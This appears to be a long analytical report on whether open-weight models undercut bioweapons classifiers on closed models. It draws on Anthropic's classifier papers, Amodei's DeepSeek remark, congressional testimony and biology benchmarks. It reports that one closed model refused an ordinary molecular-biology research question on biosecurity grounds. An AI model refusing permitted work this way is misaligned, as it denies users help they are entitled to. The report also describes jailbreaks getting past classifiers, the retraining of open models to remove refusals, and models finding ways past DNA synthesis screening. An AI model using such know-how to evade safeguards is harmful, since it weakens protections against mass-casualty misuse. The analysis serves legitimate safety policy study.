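# Whether open-weight AI models make bioweapons safeguards on closed models pointless

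## The argument and Amodei's remark about DeepSeek R1

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn a great deal of biology from their training text, and some of it could help a person turn a pathogen or a toxin into a weapon. Developers try to stop their models from giving that help, but how far they can succeed depends on how they release the model. A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner, so the company can filter and log users' requests and the model's answers. Anyone can download the numerical parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and, with suitable hardware, run it in private and modify it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells access to closed models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025.

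A refusal is when a model declines to answer, as it was trained to do. Refusals often fail against a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to withhold. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block those they score as dangerous. Refusals and classifiers are both meant to reduce uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it. A model that only repeats what is in a library book therefore provides almost no uplift.

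Critics argue that classifiers on closed models achieve little as long as anyone can download an open-weight model for free and get similar help.

### How a classifier works

Anthropic published its design in early 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The design starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that separates permitted from forbidden content. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. The researchers gave the rules to a helpful-only model, a test version without learned refusals or filters, and had it write permitted and forbidden requests and answers. They added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers on the result. One reads the request. The other reads the answer as the model produces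 it and estimates, after every word or piece of a word, how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer is cut off.

Sharma and colleagues aimed to block universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field, rather than every leak. They reason that a novice cannot check the model's science and needs detailed help at many separate steps, so an occasional leaked answer gives little uplift.

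They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version was practical enough to use, but the team tested it with automated attacks, not the long human test. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers, while raising refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

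The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), narrows that gap. It judges each answer together with the request behind it, because some harmful answers look innocent alone. A check that uses the guarded model's own internal activity, and takes very little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that takes more. This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and in over 1,700 hours of attacks nobody got all eight target questions answered in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Skilled people might still get past it. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with much effort and automated tools. Attacks that get through can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that beat the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond,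 a test of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

All of this runs on the company's servers. The classifier isn't part of the weights, so a person who downloads an open model gets no filter unless they add one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the filter on DeepSeek's official service, in which a keyword list flags suspicious conversations and a second DeepSeek model reviews them against written rules and decides whether to retract the answer. Under jailbreak prompts, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. The questions covered crime, self-harm, discrimination and many other topics, so the figures are weak evidence about weapons biology in particular. Still, DeepSeek attributes the weakness of open models under jailbreaks to "the lack of a risk control system in locally deployed models".

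An open-weight model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove them. The developer cannot see this happen or recall the copy.

### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Some open-weight model gives about as much useful help with biological weapons as the closed models behind classifiers.
2. Safeguards on an open-weight model do not bind a person who holds the weights.
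3. People whom a closed model blocks will switch to the open one.
4. Therefore classifiers on closed models prevent little.

The hardest premise to dispute is that safeguards on open-weight models do not bind. Whether those models help as much as closed ones depends on the date. They usually take some months to match a score that a closed model reached first, a delay known as the capability lag, and during those months the classifier may be restricting the only model with the ability in question. The claim of equal help also concerns *useful* help, which an exam score may not measure. The claim that people would switch to open-weight models is about their behavior, so a developer can't settle it by testing a model.

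The conclusion could also be true because no model, open or closed, gives real uplift, in which case classifiers would have little to prevent. That would be a reason to forgo any safeguard for now, whether or not open-weight models existed. The argument that open models in particular are to blame requires closed models to be dangerous enough for a filter to matter, and open models to be good enough to replace them.

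### The ChinaTalk interview

The best-known evidence in this dispute is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk. Schneider (2025) published the interview as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* on 5 February 2025. Most of it concerns export controls on computer chips, but near the end Schneider asked whether Amodei had anything to say to DeepSeek.

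According to the ChinaTalk transcript, Amodei answered that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other, "in that it had absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information". He immediately added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," but said they might be later that year or perhaps the next. He hoped first that DeepSeek's engineers would come and work in the United States, and he advised the company to take the risks seriously.

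The words "in that" make R1 the worst model for its willingness to answer, which is separate from skill. A model could attempt every question, get them all wrong, and still have no blocks. Amodei caused some of the confusion by describing what sounds like a test of what models know, then reporting what R1 would refuse to answer. His remark supports only the premise that safeguards on open models are ineffective, since by his account R1 hardly had any to begin with. He didn't say whether R1 matched closed models in useful biology, and his next sentence implies that neither open nor closed models could give dangerous help in February 2025.

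Press coverage left out much of this. Three days later, TMTPOST's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) opened by reporting that DeepSeek had "produced concerning bioweapons-related data". Nerdschalk's headline was *Anthropic CEO claims DeepSeek AI failed critical bioweapons safety test*. A reader who saw only "failed" or "poor performance" could easily conclude that R1 had shown a dangerous ability. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, read the remark more carefully. His *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) reported the missing guardrails and added that R1 was "not yet highly capable in this domain". He worried about a later open model that would lack guardrails as R1 did but match the ability of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just released under stricter protections.

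Earlier in the interview, Schneider had asked Amodei directly about open release. Amodei called the availability of weights mostly "a red herring" in business, and thought the difference between open and closed models was also overblown for some security purposes. He cared most about how powerful a model is. He would not want a very powerful model to reach China, whether by theft or by release, but a weak one did not concern him in either case.

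Amodei's remark places the danger at the point when an open model becomes powerful. That is exactly when the critics' argument would start to hold, so the remark does not defend classifiers. In the same conversation, he said Anthropic had released something "today" that made models much harder to jailbreak. He did not name it, but the timing fits Constitutional Classifiers.

By July 2026 Amodei was emphasizing openness itself more. In a statement Anthropic published that month, he wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. He opposed a ban and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

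### Anthropic's answers to Congress

The first numbers came later, from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, who testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. In the written testimony, Clark (2025) claimed that systems from companies like DeepSeek "exhibit the same risks" as American ones, without the measures that reduce them. Clark's answers to members' follow-up questions, dated 10 September 2025, are much more specific.

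*Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) reports a test of R1-0528, the May 2025 revision of R1, on 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that specialists had rated "concerning". R1-0528 refused 4 of the questions, while one Claude 4 model refused 13 and another refused 12.

| Model | Refused, of 24 | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4 | 20 |
| Claude 4 models | 13 and 12 | 11 and 12 |

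The test found a real gap, but a smaller one than the rhetoric suggested. Representative Haley Stevens had written in her question that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests", but in this test they refused about half. Clark did not specify whether classifiers were running or how much detail the answers gave, and 24 questions is a small sample. The four refusals also differ from the "absolutely no blocks" that Amodei described, though he was speaking of an earlier version and perhaps of other questions.

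Clark's account of the models' abilities matches what Amodei said in February. The original R1 temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6, but trailed on tests of reasoning and scientific understanding. R1-0528 was about six months behind in most areas and did about as well as the original on biodefence evaluations. Clark wrote that neither model had capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". This is hard to reconcile with the June statement about the same risks, unless that statement meant that the risks were equally small.

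Clark also warned that uninhibited models like R1-0528 could help people with harmful goals where properly safeguarded models would refuse. This warning is close to the critics' premise about switching, though it comes from a company that sells safeguarded models.

### Replies to the remark

DeepSeek seems never to have answered Amodei in public. Chinese readers did have access to his remarks, since ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* found full translations of the interview on WeChat, which Schneider had not expected. DeepSeek's closest thing to a reply is the safety report in the R1 paper, which Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* covered in September 2025, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. The report grants that open sharing brings risks of misuse and advises developers who build on open models to add comparable controls,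 though only willing developers will follow that advice. It also maintains that R1 keeps a "moderate level of safety" without its filter. That is defensible for ordinary, unjailbroken questions, where about a quarter of R1's answers were unsafe, close to the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A few days before the remark, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, objected that Amodei's January essay on DeepSeek and export controls relied on "internal unpublished evals", which limited the credit one could give it (*Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*). The objection applies at least as well to the bioweapons remark, because Amodei gave no questions, scores or list of rival models. Epoch AI, a research group, has since found that, apart from question-and-answer benchmarks, AI companies generally publish too little about their biological risk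 tests for outsiders to tell what the results mean. Clark's counts provide some of the missing detail, but not all of it.

Outside research partly supports Amodei's remark. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) counted ten times as many unsafe responses from R1 as from OpenAI's o3-mini. These results make it believable that R1 answered almost anything, but both papers tested general safety and didn't measure how good R1's knowledge of biology was.

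One could also object that the information was available anyway. Amodei meant to rule that out by describing the test as covering only material that is hard to find in a search or a textbook. Only people who have seen the questions can judge whether they fit that description.

Adler, who took Amodei's warning seriously, conceded that Anthropic "obviously has some incentive to say this". The AI researcher Yann LeCun went further in a dispute over a cyberattack report, accusing Anthropic of using questionable studies to get rules that would hurt open models, as The Decoder reported. The accusation came up again in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier and dozens of companies signed a letter defending open weights. Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight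 AI ban* (2026). Anthropic's incentive is a good reason to want outside tests, and those tests support Amodei's claim about R1's willingness to comply. The incentive does not explain well why he also said R1 was not dangerous, since someone trying to frighten customers away from a rival would be unlikely to say that.

The open-source developer antirez responded to the substance of the July 2026 statement. He considers open-weight models the mildest AI risk and thinks they are not yet dangerous in biology. He argues that developers release them after testing, and after similarly capable closed models have been on sale for some time, so he worries more about leaks from inside the big laboratories. If he is right about the order of events, the critics' argument has a gap, because a user blocked by a closed model has no equally good open model to use until one is released.

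## What a blocked attacker would do instead

When a classifier blocks a request, the person who sent it might download an open-weight model, go back to textbooks and search engines, or lose interest. How many attacks the classifier prevents depends on what blocked people do next and how well that works.

### Counting prevented attacks

For each blocked attacker, the harm prevented is the chance of success with unguarded help from the closed model, minus the chance with whatever the attacker uses instead. Call the chance of success *c* with the unguarded closed model, *o* with an open one and *n* with no AI. Suppose the classifier blocks *N* attackers, a share *s* of them switch to the open model, and the rest go on without AI. The expected number of successful attacks it prevents is then:

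*N* × [ *s* × (*c* − *o*) + (1 − *s*) × (*c* − *n*) ]

An attacker blocked from a closed model loses all the uplift it would have given them, unless they switch to an open-weight model, in which case they lose only the difference in uplift between the two.

The numbers in this example are all invented. A hundred attackers ask a closed model for help, and its classifier blocks 95 of them. An attacker succeeds 2% of the time with the closed model, 1.5% with an open one and 1% with no AI. If all 95 switch to the open model, each one's chance of success falls by half a percentage point, so the classifier prevents an average of 0.475 successful attacks. If half switch and half continue without AI, it prevents about 0.71. With an open model as good as the closed one, the classifier would prevent none if everyone switched, but it would still prevent 0.475 if half continued without AI.

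| What the 95 blocked attackers do | Attacks prevented if the open model is weaker (1.5%) | Attacks prevented if it is equal (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| All switch to the open model | 0.475 | 0 |
| Half switch, half use no AI | 0.71 | 0.475 |
| All go on without AI | 0.95 | 0.95 |

These figures are averages, which can make a classifier look more effective than it is. Suppose the open model equals the closed one and the more skilled half of the 95 switch to it. Suppose also that this half would succeed 3% of the time with a model and 1.5% without one, and the less skilled half 1% and 0.5%. The overall averages haven't changed, but the classifier now prevents only 0.24 attacks, because the people who don't switch were the least likely to succeed anyway.

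The formula also leaves out monitoring and delay, which both count in the classifier's favor. An attempt on a closed model leaves a record, so the company can investigate or close the account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, lists monitoring separately from refusals, as a way to catch malicious users the model has already helped. Running a downloaded model at home avoids this, but large open models need expensive hardware, so some attackers who switch would probably rent access from a hosting company. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that these hosts know which models they run and might help developers monitor them. Delay matters because an attack put off until open models catch up may meet better defenses or never happen.

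If closed models give attackers any uplift, classifiers on them are pointless only when an open model is equally capable, every blocked attacker switches to it, and monitoring and delay have no value. Critics could much more easily defend the weaker claim that classifiers become less useful as open models improve and more attackers learn to use them. Even then, classifiers could be justified, because OpenAI's policy concerns harms that start at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and Anthropic's newer classifier flags very little ordinary traffic.

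### The case for open release

People who defend open weights generally start from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other sources. Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step procedure. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defenses against it. Fourth, the analyst presents evidence that open models add to that risk. The last two steps are to assess how easily society could defend against the added risk and to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

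Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies of misuse this way and found six incomplete. The one on biological weapons had shown that open models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet, and the study offered no evidence of marginal risk. They concluded that the incomplete studies were insufficient to show that open models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong. Some of Kapoor's co-authors worked at organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so Anthropic isn't the only party to this dispute with an interest in it.

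Their procedure can also compare open models with closed ones. They warned against assuming that closed release is safer, since safeguards on closed models often failed. That warning was fair in early 2024, but it applies less to the classifiers that Anthropic tested from 2025 on. As safeguards on closed models improve, an equally capable open model adds more risk.

An open model's marginal risk equals the amount by which it reduces a classifier's value. With the same invented numbers, the classifier prevents 0.95 attacks if there is no open model, but only 0.475 if there is an open model at 1.5% and everyone switches to it. The other 0.475 attacks succeed because of the open model. Open models therefore can't both add no risk and make classifiers pointless, unless no model gives real uplift.

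There is a serious argument for that last possibility, which is that people may be stopped by a lack of materials and laboratory skill rather than a lack of information. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not help significantly more than internet access, and suggest that interventions later in the process may be stronger. One candidate is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check their customers and orders. Screening works the same way whichever model the customer used, if any.

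If materials are the main barrier, all three chances in the formula are low and close together, so neither classifiers nor open models matter much. If skill is the main barrier, the effect is harder to judge, because a model might teach some of it. OpenAI counts help with laboratory work as part of the biological ability it tracks, and tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory processes.

Open weights also have benefits that a count of attacks leaves out. Researchers need them for several kinds of work on the safety and inner workings of models. Others can repeat an experiment only if the model is still available, and companies regularly retire closed models. Small firms can build on a model they could not afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of Meta's Llama 2 models at about $6 million. The economic gain is harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos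 and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of it and inferred a likely benefit from research on open science and open-source software.

The claim that openness helps defenders comes mostly from computer security. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders can run the same searches and fix what they find. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that this will last, because defenders have to cover every flaw and an attacker needs only one. The argument is probably weaker still in biology, because a new vaccine takes months to develop, make and distribute, while a software fix can go out within days.

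### Estimates of the cost

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many more people would die if developers released open-weight models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological weapons. Greenblatt expected about 100,000 more deaths a year than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. The figure is an average over many possible futures, with no such deaths in most years and millions in a few.

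Most of the total comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt took to have killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt put the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt called the figure quite uncertain, and it is best read as an order of magnitude.

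The weakest input to the estimate is the number of people who would try. Terrorists have rarely chosen the plots that would kill the most people for the least money, which suggests that few want to maximize deaths. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but thought a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce such small probabilities. A widely reported first attack could also inspire imitators, as mass shootings do. The estimate also assumes that biological defenses stay as weak as they are today, and better DNA synthesis screening would lower the estimate.

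Greenblatt nevertheless thought that releasing these models would probably do more good than harm, because of a larger danger. Greenblatt put the chance of AI systems escaping human control at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study how to prevent that, and let the public see what AI can do. Greenblatt did not campaign for release, because it would cause deaths, but advised people worried mainly about loss of control not to campaign against it. The balance would change once models could greatly speed up AI research or sustain and copy themselves without human help, and probably also once they could speed up the development of new biological weapons.

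One reply was that safety researchers had barely used the full R1 and had worked mostly with much smaller open models. If so, developers could keep most of the research benefit by releasing only small models, at least until those become dangerous too.

If the estimate is roughly right, good safeguards on closed models, such as classifiers, save something like 100,000 lives a year for as long as no open model is above the threshold, but they lose much of that value once an open model crosses it.

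Adler expected that moment to come soon. DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within months of its preview, and Adler saw no secret technique that would keep others from repeating what Anthropic had done with Opus 4. If the "DeepSeek for bioweapons" came from outside the United States, American law could do little about it. Adler allowed that few people want to use such weapons and that laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than believed, but took little comfort in those assumptions. Anthropic had included the acquisition of materials in its tests. Adler proposed legally required testing in the United States and agreements with China, because a company can't solve the problem by protecting only its own model.

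### The moving baseline

Marginal risk depends on the baseline of models already available, and every release changes that baseline. For example, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this baseline "a moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They write that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

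Small increases in risk from successive open models can add up to a large one, and developers cannot take a release back. Suppose the invented 1% chance of success without AI rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each new open model. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds almost nothing beyond the best earlier one, but after ten releases the chance is 2%, as high as with the unguarded closed model in the example.

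The marginal comparison still works for a single decision, because a second open model adds little if an equally capable one is already out. But it can't show whether total risk has become too high. That requires a fixed baseline, and both companies have used fixed dates in places. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison for its threshold on novel weapons. Choosing a date is easier for one company than for an industry, and Zhang notes that shared baselines are often difficult to establish.

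### What the companies' own policies allow

A company could use the critics' argument to justify relaxing its own safeguards, on the grounds that they achieve little once a rival has released a dangerous model without any. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements in a given area if another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability, OpenAI's two levels of concern, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back that up.

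The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival is easy to meet when the rival's model is open-weight, since almost any filter would do. The condition about overall risk is hard to meet because, by the formula above, dropping a classifier leaves the risk unchanged only if practically every blocked attacker would have switched to an equally good model. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition is met. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the clause's special conditions do not apply to that decision.

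Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The clause may yet be changed or dropped. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new framework was coming, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still links to the 2025 version.

Anthropic's policy, in the version effective 8 July 2026, has no equivalent clause for its biological safeguards. Anthropic pledges to maintain or improve them, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and says it expects to carry out its company plans whatever others do. It no longer promises to meet, on its own, the stricter recommendations it makes for the whole industry. Earlier versions committed it to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of competitors. Anthropic dropped that commitment in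 February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic may go ahead when risk across the industry is high, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. If it does, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve the risk report alone, but if this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve it.

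Some of Anthropic's commitments instead require it to match competitors whose safety measures are strong. The firmest of these can oblige it to delay a model, but they apply only to models that can automate AI research, so they do not directly cover biology. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferred honesty about such limits to promises a company won't keep, but worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The pledge on classifiers is also voluntary, and Anthropic's board can change it after consulting the trust, provided the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

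## Benchmark comparisons of open and closed models in biology

Most of the public evidence on whether open-weight models help as much as closed ones comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Only benchmarks allow easy numerical comparison between companies or over time.

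### The general lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models in the world by four months across all subjects. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest index and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and four months is the average over all the days.

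The estimated lag depends on how "not significantly better" is defined. Index scores have some statistical error, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the data and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5% of the runs. If they had required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the leader's, the lag would have been six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

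Epoch warns that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open model reaching each step on a benchmark's scale, usually every five points. Developers of open models may tune them harder to public tests. Hosting problems could also contribute, because people who run private tests on open models often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

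The most recent figure, from December, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used a different index and a simpler rule. It measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because under this rule the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release, and DeepSeek R1 had been 130 days behind.

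Companies may reach a given score earlier with models they keep private. That matters for judging who leads the field, but a blocked attacker can't use an unreleased model either, so the lag that matters for the argument about classifiers starts at public release. A more serious limitation is that every lag figure covers only closed models that open ones have already matched. The newest closed models could stay ahead for longer or for less time.

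### Cybersecurity and the value of delay

The lag also varies by field. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on computer attacks, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

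In October 2026, Epoch estimated a longer lag for open models in cybersecurity than in general. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI cautions against extending its results to other abilities, so none of these numbers can be used as an estimate for biology. They do suggest that a general average can hide a longer lag in a particular field.

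AISI values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix weaknesses before the same ability becomes available without safeguards. A few months would help less in biology, because building vaccine stockpiles or setting up legally required DNA synthesis screening can take years.

Postponing attacks has value even if defenses don't improve. Greenblatt roughly estimates 100,000 extra deaths a year. At that rate, a four-month delay would save about 33,000 lives on average, and a seven-month delay about 58,000. This saving occurs once for each dangerous level of ability, and only if the closed models' safeguards hold during the delay.

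### What SecureBio's tests measure

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, has developed four knowledge tests that developers of both open and closed models use. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. It asks about practical laboratory work with viruses, especially why experiments fail, and leaves out openly hazardous material. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

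Two later tests follow the same design. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with a few human pathogens whose misuse especially worries experts. Questions typically list four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong one. With six statements there are 64 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds less than 2% of the time. A score of 60% is therefore much better than the same score on an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

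World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 written-answer questions that draw on knowledge only a few specialists have. A grader checks each answer against a list of points it must include and errors it must avoid.

### Open and closed scores

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the open-weight developer Reflection, has the fullest set of open-model scores. It includes results for Reflection's own model, Beam, and 12 others. For closed models, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the next flagship, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organizations in June. OpenAI turned off its biological filters for both rounds of testing, so the scores are a better measure of the models' knowledge than of the answers a customer would get.

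| Test | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% | about 60% | 33% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% | – | 31% |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% | 68% | 14% |

Kimi K3 scored almost the same as a closed flagship model on routine laboratory methods but 20 points lower on rare specialist knowledge. The closed model came out about a month before K3's weights were due.

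The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. Reflection used a version of the HPCT dated July 2026, so SecureBio must have given GPT-5.5 an earlier one in April. Reflection also had three open models grade the WCB answers by majority vote, ran each test three times where SecureBio usually ran it at least ten, and gave no credit for answers that hit a length limit. SecureBio's April report gives GPT-5.5 53.2% on WCB, but its report on GPT-5.6 Sol puts GPT-5.5 about nine points below Sol's 68%, or about 59%. If scores for nearly the same model can differ by six points, the differences on the MBCT and HPCT mean little. The WCB gap is probably too large to explain this way.

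The gap between open and closed models may also represent a long lag. SecureBio found that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got 56.2% of the WCB questions it answered, while Kimi K3 scored about 47%. Kimi K3's weights were due at the end of July 2026, so the best open model was still behind a closed one more than seven months older on this test. That result depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions, and counting those as wrong lowers its score to about 47%, the same as Kimi K3's. Leaving refusals out makes more sense for comparing knowledge, although the refused questions might have been harder than the rest.

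The table omits the VCT because the sources used different questions. GPT-5.5's 52% is for the full test, including questions with images. Reflection used only the 107 text-only questions from a newer 279-question version. GLM-5.2 had the highest score on those, 56.4%, and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%. GLM-5.2's higher score therefore does not show that it knows more virology than GPT-5.5.

Reflection also gave the models tools and set them longer computer tasks. Three open models succeeded in every completed attempt at a DNA design exercise. On a harder task, getting sequences past synthesis screening software, Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%. SecureBio set a similar task for a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reliably found a known way past one commercial screening program, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. Both tasks took place entirely on computers,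 and neither developer ordered any DNA to test the designs. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards in place refused the screening task, so ordinary customers could not use the closed model's greater ability.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) is a much smaller comparison, in which a molecular biologist graded several models' reports on an ordinary research question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85% at their highest effort settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 75% at its "high" setting, and Kimi K3 got the same score at that setting. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, while Opus 5's cost $2.15. One question graded by one judge is thin evidence, but the result agrees with the MBCT result.

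Together, these results suggest that open models have nearly caught up with closed ones in the everyday laboratory knowledge that beginners lack, but still trail in rare expertise. If so, the classifiers on closed models now withhold more from trained attackers than from novices. This still has some value, since SecureBio concluded after testing GPT-5.5 that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was still a critical concern. But Anthropic designed its classifiers largely with novices in mind.

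A fairer comparison would test every model with the same procedure. SecureBio now does this on a public dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years of models, with identical settings for each evaluation. The dashboard also has a Bio Capabilities Index, calculated by the same method as Epoch's general index, so researchers could use it to estimate how many months open models lag behind closed ones in biology, though the dashboard's announcement doesn't give a figure.

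The newest models may have narrowed the gap again. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models, with no clear improvement in biology. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out the same month, too late for Reflection's comparison. If closed models have stopped improving on these tests, open models could catch up, but the tests may also have become too easy to measure further progress.

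### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Reflection tested open models as their developers released them, but an attacker could train one further. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how much this would improve the model's performance in biology. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert staff, OpenAI's own training methods and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology while using a web browser.

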